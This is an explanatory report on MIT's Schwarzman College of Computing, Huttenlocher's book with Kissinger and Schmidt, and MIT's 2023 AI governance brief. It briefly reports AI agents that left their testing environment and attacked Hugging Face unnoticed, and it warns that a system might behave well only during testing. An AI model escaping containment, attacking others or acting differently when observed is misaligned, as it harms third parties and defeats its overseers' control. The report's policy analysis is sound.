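# The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and MIT's AI Policy Briefs

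## How the college was founded, paid for and organised

The MIT Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing is a division of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a private university in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It teaches and does research in computer science and artificial intelligence (AI), and it works with MIT's other departments on using computing in their fields. MIT announced the college on 15 October 2018 and named it after Stephen A. Schwarzman, the chairman, chief executive and co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, who gave $350 million to found it. Its first dean, the computer scientist Dan Huttenlocher, also led a series of policy briefs that began to appear in 2023. These short papers make recommendations to US lawmakers on governing AI.

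Much of the college's work concerns machine learning, the branch of AI in which a computer derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. MIT planned the college four years before the release of ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. The founders spoke of AI mostly as a tool that every discipline would need, and as a field in which the United States had to keep its lead.

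### The gift and the $1 billion

In 2018, MIT announced a $1 billion commitment to the whole project, including $350 million from Schwarzman. *MIT reshapes itself to shape the future*, from MIT News, reported a further $300 million in other support. MIT therefore had $650 million in hand or pledged on the day of the announcement, and its senior administrators were still raising the rest. MIT's *Report of the President* for 2018–19 gives a figure of $1.1 billion for the whole initiative.

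MIT wanted the money for a headquarters building, a new deanship and 50 new faculty posts, which it expected to nearly double its academic capacity in computing and AI. The plan's smaller items were graduate fellowships in ethics and AI, seed grants for faculty, visiting fellowships for people from government, industry and journalism, and forums where national leaders would help "to shape policies around the ethics of AI". MIT did not break down the $1 billion by item in its announcement.

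The idea grew out of conversations between Schwarzman, the donor, and L. Rafael Reif, then MIT's president. Yale Daily News (2018), the student paper at Schwarzman's old university, reported that the two first met in 2015 and discussed the direction of AI at brief meetings in New York and Davos over the next two years. In the year before the announcement, MIT administrators drafted a concrete plan in response to Schwarzman's suggestions, according to a New York Times report that the Yale paper cited. Schwarzman hoped that the college would be a "clarion call to our government" to invest heavily in AI.

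Reif, the provost Martin Schmidt (MIT's chief academic and budget officer) and the dean of engineering Anantha Chandrakasan consulted professors before the college was publicly announced. It is doubtful how much the professors decided. MIT's board of trustees endorsed the college on 5 October, ten days before the announcement. The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, reported that Susan Silbey, who chaired the faculty and took part in the consultations, told a faculty meeting soon afterwards: "The college has been created, but it has not been designed."

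### How the college fits into MIT

MIT has five schools: architecture and planning; engineering; humanities, arts and social sciences; management; and science. It gave the college the job of linking them, rather than making it a sixth school of the same kind. Schmidt promised that the college would be "connective tissue for the whole Institute". MIT called the creation of the college its most significant structural change since the early 1950s, when it set up its schools of management and of humanities and social sciences.

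One reason for the change was student demand for computing. Forty per cent of the most recent graduating class had majored in electrical engineering and computer science, alone or with another subject. Reif wanted to educate "bilinguals", people in fields such as biology or history who were also skilled in computing. In an interview for The Tech's *Dan Huttenlocher named College of Computing dean*, Huttenlocher said that many fields use serious mathematics, and each uses its own kind. He expected the same to happen with computing over some decades, without it absorbing the other departments as some people at MIT feared. He also saw a conflict in the plan, because a discipline has to keep its depth, as its own specialists judge it, while the rest of the university wants it spread widely.

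Of the 50 new posts, 25 are core posts in computer science and in "artificial intelligence and decision-making", whose holders belong to the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS). The other 25 are shared between the college and another department. In August 2020, MIT's *Six strategic areas identified for shared faculty hiring in computing* (2020) limited the shared hiring to six areas of inquiry, which the university had picked through an institute-wide planning process.

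To fill a shared post, the college and a department search together in one of those areas. The new hire joins both that department and either EECS or the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society within the college. Bailey Flanigan, an assistant professor, holds one such post in political science and EECS. The college's *New Faculty (2025-2026)* describes her research as combining game theory, algorithms and statistics with survey methods to strengthen democratic participation. Her subjects include deliberative minipublics, which are panels of ordinary citizens who study a public question and recommend an answer. Organisers usually draw the members by lot from volunteers. If the volunteers are older or better educated than the population, a plain lottery produces an unrepresentative panel, so organisers need an algorithm that balances the panel and still gives each volunteer a fair chance.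 Designing one takes both skill with algorithms and an interest in political representation.

When MIT advertised a shared post in finance and computer science, to start in July 2026, it asked for undergraduate and graduate teaching, student advising and research across both fields.

The same sharing runs through the administration. The table gives the units that MIT listed under the college's dean in June 2026.

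| Unit | Also reports to |
|---|---|
| Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science | Dean, School of Engineering |
| Institute for Data, Systems, and Society, with its Technology and Policy Program | Dean, School of Engineering |
| Operations Research Center | Dean, Sloan School of Management |
| MIT AI Hardware Program | Dean, School of Engineering |
| MIT and HPI AI and Creativity Hub | Director, Morningside Academy for Design |
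| Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | No one else |
| Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems | No one else |
| Center for Computational Science and Engineering | No one else |
| Abdul Latif Jameel Clinic for Machine Learning in Health | No one else |
| MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence | No one else |
| MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab | No one else |

Four smaller programmes also report only to the dean: the ethics programme, a teaching programme called Common Ground, a postdoctoral fellowship and the MIT-Amazon Science Hub.

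Most of the laboratories therefore report only to the college's dean, but he shares authority over all the new professors. Every core post is in EECS, every shared post has its college half in EECS or the data institute, and both of those units also report to the dean of engineering. Flanigan's two departments report to three deans in total, because political science belongs to the humanities school. This arrangement spared MIT a fight over taking its largest department away from engineering, but the college can do little hiring without someone else's agreement.

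### From announcement to opening

Sources disagree about when the college opened, mainly because they count different events as the opening. The Tech (2025) put the "opening" in 2018, the year of the announcement. The Associated Press wrote in February 2019 that the college "is opening next week", referring to a three-day celebration on 26–28 February (*Group At MIT Wants A Celebration For A New College Canceled*, 2019). MIT itself planned to open the college in September 2019. Other accounts date its formal establishment to 1 January 2020.

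The college was not yet operating on either of the two earlier dates, because its dean had not started work. MIT named Huttenlocher as dean on 21 February 2019, five days before the celebration, and he was to start that summer (Matheson, 2019, *Dan Huttenlocher named inaugural dean of MIT Schwarzman College of Computing*). The software company VectorShift, in its profile of him as a company director, says he started in August 2019. Working groups of faculty, staff and students, whose subjects included the college's structure, appointments and degrees, were not due to report until May. September 2019 is the best date for the start of operations, and January 2020 for the formal structure.

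### Objections on campus

The celebration drew the first organised opposition. On 14 February 2019 eighteen students, alumni, staff and faculty, three of them professors, published *Celebrating war criminals at MIT’s ‘ethical’ College of Computing* (2019), a guest column in The Tech. They argued that MIT could not credibly promise an ethical college while taking Schwarzman's money and inviting speakers such as Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. They objected that Schwarzman had advised Donald Trump, that Blackstone had spent millions against an affordable-housing measure in California, and that he had hosted the Saudi crown prince after the Saudi government put $20 billion into Blackstone. They added that MIT had hosted the prince too. They criticised Kissinger over the bombing of Cambodia and Laos and the overthrow of Chile's elected government. They asked MIT to cancel the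 event and apologise for the invitation.

MIT had said that the college would teach ethics. In *How will the College of Computing teach ethics*, the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman (2019) asked which ethics that would be when the new dean sat on Amazon's board. Another contributor to The Tech wrote that the working groups lacked experts on ethics, and that graduate students in EECS were hearing from their department or advisers that nothing would change. A third thought that there were many better ways to spend a billion dollars. The Tech also ran a piece on what the college could do for MIT and for society.

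MIT's provost, Schmidt, replied in a statement quoted in *Met by protesters, Kissinger speaks at MIT on AI* (Lantow). He noted that Kissinger had written in The Atlantic about the ethics and dangers of AI, "topics directly relevant to the launch program", and hoped that the event would let many voices explore the social effects of AI. This explains the invitation to Kissinger but does not answer the complaint about Schwarzman's money. A Blackstone spokeswoman, responding for Schwarzman, said that AI was urgent and "should transcend politics". *MIT Is Dedicating a College to Stephen Schwarzman* (Dobush, 2019) reported that Reif had already declined, earlier that month, to cut ties with Saudi government bodies over the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, although many faculty and students had urged him to.

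The protest took place on 28 February, while Schwarzman, Reif and Kissinger spoke in a nearby auditorium. An organiser told The Tech that about 150 people were there at its height and about 300 attended in total (*Protesters gather against College of Computing celebration*, 2019). Lantow put the crowd at around 100. The protesters set up a one-storey inflatable missile and later carried it to Reif's office. A petition against defence-industry funding for the college, which also demanded that MIT withdraw Huttenlocher's appointment, had 157 signatures by early March. Another, to take Schwarzman's name off the college, had 86 when Yale Daily News reported on it. These are small numbers for a university with more than 11,000 students, though the signature counts are weak evidence of how many others agreed.

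At the college's celebration, Kissinger told the audience that "technology is way ahead of the humanists", according to The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019). He later wrote a book about AI with the new dean, Huttenlocher. MIT kept the college's name and kept Huttenlocher, who was still listed as an Amazon director in a VectorShift profile with figures for 2025.

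### The ethics programme

The college teaches ethics mainly through a programme called Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC), which grew out of one of the 2019 working groups. Marc Aidinoff, a graduate student in that group, hoped to "integrate this into the DNA of the college". SERC helps instructors across MIT put ethical questions into technical courses, so that students meet them while learning to build systems. It also supports research on the social effects of computing. The college lists five SERC activities: a scholars programme, postdoctoral posts, published case studies, a research symposium and a prize called Envisioning the Future of Computing.

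The scholar and postdoc positions are similar to the fellowships that MIT promised in 2018. The complaint about missing ethics experts is also weaker than it was. In January 2026 Brian Hedden, a professor in the Department of Linguistics and Philosophy, became co-associate dean for SERC, according to the MIT Office of the Provost's *Leadership announcements from around the Institute*. These changes do not fully answer the 2019 objection, because the signatories were asking whose money MIT should accept, which a teaching programme cannot settle.

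### The college in 2026

Eight years after the announcement, MIT has kept most of the promises that outsiders can check, some of them late. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing has been hiring for the 25 shared posts since 2021 and, by its own count, had filled 20 of them by June 2026. The core posts are harder to track because each year's hires fill a mix of the college's new posts and older posts in the departments. The college welcomed 10 new professors in June 2024, who joined 40 hired earlier (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, 2024), and 11 more followed in 2025, but this total of about 60 does not mean that the 50 new posts are full. In May 2026 the college had no open search for shared or core posts.

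The School of Engineering has also adopted the college's model of shared faculty searches and hired its first shared professor, Mark Rau, according to *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing welcomes 11 new faculty for 2025*, a notice from MIT's humanities school.

MIT planned to finish the headquarters in 2022, then moved the date to 2023. The building is now in use, and the dean has his office there. At its opening ceremony, Reif thanked Schwarzman for his part in "envisioning this magnificent space" (*Schwarzman College of Computing Building Dedication*) and gave him an early sketch of the building by the architects, Skidmore, Owings & Merrill.

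Common Ground handles the college's teaching across disciplines. One of its courses, Modeling with Machine Learning, covers the basic methods and has students apply them to problems in their own subjects. In July 2026 the college modelled a week-long workshop for teachers at other institutions, the AI Educators Pilot, on that course. Diehl (2026), in *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing launches pilot to help educators teach AI*, reported 19 participants from seven colleges and universities, among them Allen University, Marshall University and the University of North Texas. They worked through the course's demonstrations and exercises and adapted them for their own classrooms. Huttenlocher's reasoning was that training one instructor reaches many students. The pilot was small, and it will be some time before anyone can tell whether the participants' students learn more.

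Private donors still play a large role in the college. Jake and Robin Reynolds supported the pilot. In September 2026 David Siegel, co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, became an MIT Innovation Fellow working with the college, according to MIT News' *MIT welcomes David Siegel SM ’86, PhD ’91* (2026). Siegel also co-chairs the college's external advisory committee, and the Quest for Intelligence, one of the units under the dean, is now named after his family.

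Huttenlocher was still dean that month, seven years into the job. Asu Ozdaglar is his deputy dean for academics and also heads EECS. The two of them wrote the main policy brief with a third author.

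## Dan Huttenlocher and The Age of AI

### Career and outside posts

Huttenlocher's research is in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. He studied computing and experimental psychology at the University of Michigan, earned a doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988, and joined the computer science faculty at Cornell University the same year. He also worked for 12 years as a scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California before leaving to co-found Intelligent Markets, a financial technology company, in 2000. In 2010 he won the Longuet-Higgins Award for fundamental advances in computer vision.

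In 1998 Huttenlocher chaired the task force that created Cornell's Faculty of Computing and Information Science, and in 2009 he became its dean. In 2012 he became the first dean of Cornell Tech, a graduate school in New York City that grew out of a joint bid by Cornell and the Technion, an Israeli university, in a city-run competition. According to Matheson, Huttenlocher put computer scientists there on the same faculty as specialists in law, management and design. MIT hired him in 2019 to attempt something similar across a whole university.

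Huttenlocher has sat on the board of the glass maker Corning since February 2015 and on Amazon's since September 2016. Both companies nominated him again in 2026. Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) lists him as chair of the board's security committee, and Corning's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists him as chair of the board's information technology committee. The staff biography on MIT's website, *Daniel Huttenlocher*, lists both board seats as current. He was also on the board of the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, from 2010 to 2022, and chaired the board from 2018.

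Huttenlocher's seat on Amazon's board bears most on how to read his policy advice. Amazon sells access to AI models through Bedrock, which more than 100,000 companies use, so new rules on AI could affect its costs and its customers. Amazon also cites *The Age of AI* among its reasons for having him on the board. On Kissinger's website, the author notes under the 2019 and 2023 articles he wrote with Kissinger and Schmidt list his university posts but omit Amazon, although the 2019 article discusses Amazon's Alexa. That passage doesn't promote Alexa, and warns that people may grow attached to a machine that cannot return the feeling, but readers should have been told of his Amazon role so they could judge the passage for themselves.

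### From Kissinger's essay to the book

Kissinger wrote about AI on his own before he wrote about it with the others. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay for The Atlantic that The GovLab (2018) excerpted, he argued that the printing press had so far changed modern history more than any other invention. He wrote that it had let the Age of Reason gradually replace the Age of Religion, and that AI was now bringing a more sweeping change.

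By then he had begun meeting Huttenlocher and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, to discuss the subject. After three years of meetings, they published *The Metamorphosis* in The Atlantic in August 2019. Their book, *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future*, followed in 2021. Its seven chapters, as listed in Krishna Kumar's review, range from the history of technology and human thought to network platforms, security and human identity. In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, the three men applied the same ideas to it in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal.

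### The argument

*The Age of AI* starts with AlphaZero, a chess program made by DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company. Its developers gave it the rules but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. In less than 24 hours it was stronger than any grandmaster or earlier program. Some of its moves looked wrong to experts, who then began to study them for ideas. The book presents this as evidence that AI can find patterns that people have missed after centuries of looking.

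AlphaZero could not explain why its moves were good. A machine-learning system adjusts a very large number of internal values until its outputs succeed, and a person cannot read a reason from those values. *The Age of AI* compares such a system to the oracle at Delphi, whose listeners had to work out the meaning for themselves. People can still use the result immediately, as a chess player can copy a move before understanding it.

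From this, Huttenlocher and his co-authors draw their main claim, that AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding", as they put it in The Wall Street Journal. They argue that knowledge and understanding have advanced together since the Enlightenment because scientists reached their results by steps that others could test and teach, whereas AI supplies the result without the steps. It matters a great deal whether this limitation is permanent or only applies to current tools. In 2019 they wrote that AI systems struggle to explain themselves "today, and perhaps inherently". By 2023 they had dropped the "perhaps" without giving a new argument.

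The book applies the idea to what the authors call network platforms, such as search engines and social networks, which become more valuable as more people use them. AI on these platforms selects what each user sees. In The Atlantic, they had warned that AI can open new fields of knowledge but can also narrow people's choice of information and help suppress challenging ideas. They added that governments had gained an unprecedented ability to monitor the movements of hundreds of millions of people.

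Finally, they apply their argument to war. Nuclear deterrence works when each side knows roughly what the other has and expects retaliation, and arms-control treaties support it by letting inspectors see the weapons. An AI-designed weapon or tactic may be valuable only while the enemy does not know about it. A state that disclosed it in negotiations would lose the advantage, so every state has a reason to hide what it has. Each then faces rivals of unknown strength, and fear may tempt one of them to strike first. This part of the argument is stronger than the part about knowledge, because it depends only on states keeping secrets from their rivals and would hold even if AI's makers fully understood it.

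### Halicin as a test of the claim

One of the book's examples comes from MIT. In a 2020 paper in *Cell*, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues described a search for new antibiotics. They trained a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, on molecules they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*. The network treated each molecule as a graph of atoms joined by bonds and learned which structures were associated with stopping the bacterium's growth. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*, a review article, gives the number of training molecules as 2,335, while *Machine Learning in Antibacterial Drug Design* gives 2,560. The larger figure probably includes duplicates.

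The team then ran two screens, which later accounts often merge. The first covered the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of 6,111 compounds, and identified halicin, an existing compound first intended for diabetes, according to *Novel Antibacterial Approaches and Therapeutic Strategies*. The second covered about 107 million molecules from the ZINC15 database and identified eight other antibacterial compounds, two of them potent against a broad range of bacteria, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs*. Finding halicin among several thousand known compounds was a less dramatic feat than finding it among 107 million would have been.

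In laboratory tests, halicin stopped the growth of *E. coli* and was effective against the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. In mice, it worked against *Clostridioides difficile* and a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resisted every standard antibiotic. These results show that the network had found a compound with real antibacterial effects, though success in mice does not show that a drug will cure people.

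The network gave no reason for choosing halicin, but the researchers went on to find out how the drug works. It breaks down the difference in acidity across the bacterium's membrane, which the cell needs to make energy. Its chemistry was also partly familiar. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that two older antibiotics, nitrofurantoin and metronidazole, also carry a nitro group on a five-membered ring. The case therefore does not support the claim in *Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt take on AI* (2021), a largely favourable review of the book, that the algorithm had detected aspects of reality that people "may never comprehend".

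Halicin does fit the more modest claim that people can use an AI system's result before they understand it. But this was true of medicine long before AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. The network made the search faster and broader, and researchers found the explanation afterwards through ordinary experiments. Researchers are also trying to show what drives a model's predictions. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*, from October 2026, applies methods for doing this to the search for antibiotics in natural products.

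### ChatGPT and the printing press

The 2023 article returned to Kissinger's earlier comparison between AI and printing, this time to stress the differences. It argued that printing spread human thought widely and let scholars check one another's findings, while ChatGPT distils a huge body of existing writing into a single answer with no sources and no identifiable author. It predicted that fluent answers would make people overconfident, a problem that researchers call automation bias and that already occurs with much simpler software.

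They tested this on a subject Kissinger could judge by asking ChatGPT for six references on his thoughts on technology. The list looked plausible, but only one title was real, and its date was wrong. ChatGPT had invented the other five. This was one informal trial of an early version, but it illustrates the worry well, because few readers other than Kissinger would have spotted the fakes at a glance.

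Other parts of the article are much weaker. The authors wrote that observation creates reality in quantum theory, and suggested that fast machine observers might therefore "alter the fabric of reality itself". Physicists disagree about how to interpret measurement in quantum theory, but an ordinary detector counts as a measuring device, and nothing in the theory gives AI a special role. The passage adds nothing to the case about knowledge. Gizmodo mocked the article for fearing a program that could not do elementary arithmetic, though later models can.

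### What the authors recommend

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher treat AI's advance as unstoppable, so their proposals are about living with it. In 2019 they listed ideas that they had discussed, some more practical than others:

- programming digital assistants to refuse philosophical questions, especially about the bounds of reality
- requiring a person to take part in high-stakes judgements such as reading X-rays
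- running simulations in which AI practises applying ambiguous human values
- auditing AI systems and correcting them when they misjudge those values
- founding a field of AI ethics on the model of bioethics.

They also wanted a way to disconnect an AI system from its network. In the book they added that the United States should develop military AI, rather than leave it to countries with other values, while the major powers pursue arms control. But by their own account of deterrence, states have good reason to refuse the disclosure that arms control needs, and they do not resolve this tension. In a further article for The Wall Street Journal, which MIT News summarised, they called for a government-run US commission on AI staffed by thinkers from many fields.

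By 2023 they were putting more weight on education and habit. They wrote that language models should indicate where their answers are uncertain, and that teachers should train people to question those answers. They held that "strong cultural norms, rather than legal enforcement" would have to limit society's reliance on machines to decide what is true. Huttenlocher gave law a much larger role in the policy briefs he led later that year. The educational advice has carried over into the college's work. According to Diehl, Ozdaglar said of the 2026 workshop for teachers that the college wanted students to be "critical thinkers about AI, not just users of the technology".

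### The reviews

Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman criticized the book in The American Prospect (2021). Whittaker was then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and Suchman is an anthropologist of technology. They rejected the claim that AI is inevitable. They argued that the public can choose whether to adopt it, and that campaigns against facial recognition and the surveillance of workers had already had some success. They thought that calling AI inevitable served large technology companies, whose growth depends on AI being used everywhere, and that the book presented those companies as too important to the nation to regulate or break up.

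In the 2019 article, the authors had already answered that attempts to halt AI would leave the future to others. This is a serious point about rivalry between states, and it makes it hard to see how one country could stop the technology alone. But it does not answer Whittaker and Suchman's point about particular uses, since a city can ban facial recognition by its police whatever foreign laboratories do. The authors come closer to their critics in the book's conclusion, where they write that AI's advance may be inevitable but "its ultimate destination is not".

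Whittaker and Suchman also counted the examples and found that most came from Google or companies it had bought, among them AlphaZero, the language model BERT and the protein-structure program AlphaFold. They called this product placement. Halicin is an exception, and AlphaZero and AlphaFold would belong in any book on the subject, but the pattern is worth knowing because of Schmidt's past at Google. They noted that Schwarzman's gift had founded Huttenlocher's college but didn't mention his seat on Amazon's board, which would have helped their case. They were less convincing when they put the word "advances" in quotation marks and attributed AI's progress mainly to concentrated data and computing power. Those resources mattered, but the progress was real and has continued.

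They also objected that the book leaves out harm to the climate, labour, and most of the research on how AI reproduces racial and sexual inequality. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, quoted the book's reply to the problem of bias, that it "is not limited to AI". The book's example is the pulse oximeter, which overestimates blood oxygen in people with dark skin. The example is accurate, but bias in other devices does not make biased AI less of a problem, and it is a reason to test both.

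The same reviewer complained that the authors want people to accept an AI system's refusal of credit or a job interview without explanation. That is hard to reconcile with their 2023 article, in which they urge people to question AI's answers, and the reviewer may have mistaken a prediction for a recommendation. The objection to the book's proposal for licensing AI systems is better. A system could behave well only during the test, just as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only under test conditions.

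*Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt take on AI*, one of the friendlier reviews, praised the discussion of security but called the chapter on platforms "mealy-mouthed". It complained that the book's authors want a partnership between people and machines without saying how to achieve it, and faulted them for ignoring China's use of technology in imprisoning Uyghurs. Sutherlin (2023), a political scientist writing in the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, found the book vague and thinly researched. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) was warmer, calling it "fascinating" and taking seriously its warning that AI would challenge the primacy of human reason.

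## The main policy brief: applying existing law to AI

Seven months after the ChatGPT article, Huttenlocher circulated a draft on how US law should treat AI. He wrote it with Ozdaglar and David Goldston, the director of MIT's Washington Office. They dated the first draft 26 September 2023 and the final version 28 November, and MIT (2023) announced it on 11 December.

In *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance*, Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston (2023) aim to keep the United States ahead in AI and to spread its benefits widely while protecting security, privacy, safety and democratic values. Their advisory committee of thirteen scholars included the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, the political scientist Adam Berinsky, several computer scientists, and Luis Videgaray, a former finance minister of Mexico. None of the thirteen held a post in law, a notable gap for a paper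 that leaves so much to the courts.

The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *AI Policy Briefs* lists four topical briefs alongside the main one. Three came out in 2023, on large language models, pro-worker AI and labels for AI-generated content. The fourth, on AI in schools, followed in July 2024.

### How the rules would work

The central rule is that if US law regulates an activity done without AI, it should also regulate that activity done with AI. The agency that already oversees the activity should write and enforce the AI rules, and governments should follow them too when they use AI in policing or setting bail. MIT EECS's *MIT group releases white papers on governance of AI* gives the example of medicine. It is already illegal to impersonate a doctor, so using AI to diagnose patients while posing as one should break the same law. Huttenlocher reasoned that society has already worked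 out which activities are high-risk, so lawmakers can start with those.

For example, suppose that a software vendor builds a hiring tool on GPT-4, the general-purpose model that OpenAI released in March 2023, and sells it to an employer. The tool ranks Black applicants below white applicants with the same qualifications. Federal law already forbids racial discrimination in hiring, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the ban. Under the MIT proposal, the ban would still apply to the employer when software does the ranking, and the commission would still enforce it.

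The law also has to define AI. Huttenlocher and colleagues would define it by what it does, for example as "any technology for making decisions or recommendations, or for generating content". They avoided technical terms such as "foundation model" because these are hard to define and may become obsolete. The hiring tool fits their definition, but so does a spreadsheet that scores applicants by years of experience. Such a broad definition does little harm as long as the rules are about hiring, but it would be a nuisance if the law required separate paperwork for every such spreadsheet.

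Before releasing the tool, the vendor would have to declare its intended purpose, and that purpose would determine which rules apply. A tool declared as ranking job applications would fall under employment law, and one declared as detecting signs of depression would fall under medical regulators. Agencies could set rules for how detailed a declaration must be, or courts could settle the question case by case. According to the brief, relying on courts would leave companies with more uncertainty but adapt better as AI changed, and it would work only if buyers knew enough to make demands of AI companies and could enforce their contracts.

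Audits would then check how the tool performs. Before release, an auditor could feed it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. But test applicants may differ from the people who actually apply, so a tool can pass and still discriminate in use. An audit after release can use the real applicants, but it needs the employer's confidential records. The brief would allow both kinds, run by the government, buyers or outside firms. It warns that a company can rig an audit to hide a problem, so it calls for public standards. These could come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or from a nonprofit like the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

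Courts would enforce much of this. If the tool broke the law and nobody had audited it properly, a judge could impose heavier liability on the vendor. Vendors would then have a reason to pay for audits even where no agency required them.

### Who answers for the hiring tool

The hiring tool is built on top of GPT-4, and Huttenlocher and colleagues call such a combination of AI systems an AI stack. The vendor and the employer are mainly responsible for how the whole stack behaves. OpenAI may share responsibility if GPT-4 does not perform as promised. The table applies the brief's rules to five versions of the case.

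| What went wrong | Who answers |
|---|---|
| The vendor tuned the tool on biased hiring decisions from the past | The vendor and the employer |
| OpenAI guaranteed that GPT-4 would score matching applications alike, and it did not | The vendor and the employer, with OpenAI sharing responsibility |
| OpenAI promised nothing about hiring, but could have foreseen the use and neither blocked it nor warned about it | The vendor and the employer, and OpenAI too if lawmakers or courts adopt stricter liability for foreseeable uses |
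| The vendor used a free open-source model instead of GPT-4, and the model was biased | The vendor, which answers for the model as well, and the employer |
| The employer got round the vendor's safeguards in a way that the vendor could not have foreseen or prevented | The employer |

The last row is a "fork in the toaster" case. Someone who sticks a fork in a toaster cannot blame the manufacturer, as long as people generally know about toasters and electricity. In most cases the provider of an AI system would be responsible by default. To shift the blame to the user, the provider would have to show that the user should have known better and that it could not have foreseen or prevented the misuse.

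An employer who tells the tool to favour young applicants should know that this is illegal, but the vendor remains responsible too, because it could easily have foreseen and blocked the instruction. If the vendor had blocked it and the employer then disguised applicants' ages as an "energy score", the vendor would have a much better defence. MIT EECS described the test more loosely, in terms of what a user could reasonably know, and left out the provider's burden of proof, which gives the test its force against companies.

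The contract between the vendor and OpenAI is a weaker part of the scheme. The brief advises vendors to ask for enforceable guarantees, but a small vendor has little bargaining power over the supplier of a leading model, and if the supplier refuses, the vendor has no guarantee to enforce. Making suppliers liable for foreseeable uses would protect vendors better, because a supplier could not plausibly claim that hiring was an unforeseeable use.

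Courts have started to consider the vendor's share of liability. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, a maker of screening software, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated, but it supports the brief's position that existing law can apply to the company that supplies the tool.

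### General-purpose AI and the proposed agency

OpenAI could not list every use of GPT-4, a general-purpose AI system, in advance. For such systems, Huttenlocher and colleagues suggested that the government require providers to disclose whether they intend certain sensitive uses, such as giving medical advice. Providers would also need guardrails, technical limits that prevent unintended uses. Warnings would have to appear where users would see them, not in "pages of small print".

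The brief listed two further duties the government could impose. Providers might have to monitor their systems after release, as drug companies monitor medicines, and report the kinds of problems the government specified. They might also have to pilot a new system with a limited group before releasing it widely. In the hiring case, OpenAI could learn through monitoring that many companies were using GPT-4 to rank applicants, and it could then hardly claim that this use was unforeseeable.

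The authors thought that Congress might need a new agency, with as narrow a remit as possible, for matters that neither existing agencies nor audits could handle. It could hire technical experts to advise other regulators. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, would still regulate AI for medical diagnosis. Congress could instead give the job to an existing agency, provided that the agency had the prestige to attract such experts and no political quarrels that would interfere with the work.

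A self-regulatory organisation might do much of the detailed work. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under a federal regulator. Huttenlocher told MIT EECS that AI changes quickly and needs a responsive regulator, and that the government would not be "handing over the keys to the store". An industry body can pay for expertise that a government agency may struggle to afford, but it can also write rules that suit its largest members. Readers may want to weigh that risk knowing that Huttenlocher sits on Amazon's board. The federal overseer would need enough experts of its own to notice such rules.

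### Where existing law runs out

Some laws depend on what a person meant to do. The brief notes in a parenthesis that AI has no intentions but that its developers and users may, and it leaves the problem open. US law partly addresses the problem for the hiring tool. An applicant can prove deliberate discrimination, which requires intent, or can show that a hiring practice disproportionately excludes one group and isn't necessary for the job. The second route, called disparate impact, suits AI well because it doesn't require proof of intent. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Applicants can still sue for themselves, but the order shows how much the MIT approach depends on the agencies' willingness to enforce the law.

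Criminal law is harder to apply to AI. The Florida Attorney General announced that state prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation after reading chat logs between ChatGPT and the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A person who knowingly helped plan a shooting would be an accomplice, but ChatGPT cannot be one. Prosecutors would probably have to show that people at OpenAI had the required knowledge or intent, and those people may never have seen the conversation.

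Other uses of AI have no human equivalent that an agency regulates. For example, many people treat chatbots as confidants, but no agency regulates what a friend may tell a lonely teenager. The proposed agency could have covered such chatbots, but its narrow scope would have made them easy to leave out.

The authors also wrote that accurate, understandable explanations of an AI system's results are "not currently possible and may never be", a more cautious position than the ChatGPT article's. They asked instead for interpretability, meaning some sense of which factors influenced a result, and suggested stricter rules or liability for systems that offer less of it. The lack of explanations weakens the scheme less than it might seem, because an auditor can detect discrimination without them by comparing results for matched applications. But an employer that has to justify its hiring tool in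 court would still struggle if nobody could say why the tool preferred one applicant.

The brief's more serious omission is loss of control, in which an AI system takes harmful actions that its operators did not intend and cannot stop in time. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models left their testing environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told them.

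Most of the MIT scheme would have missed this. OpenAI had not released the models, so there was no declared purpose to check, no buyer with a contract and no user to share the blame. Pilots and monitoring after release would have come too late. In 2023 many AI researchers were already warning publicly about loss of control, so the brief could have addressed it. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* lists loss of control among the risks a new statute should cover.

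### The case for the EU's approach, and against it

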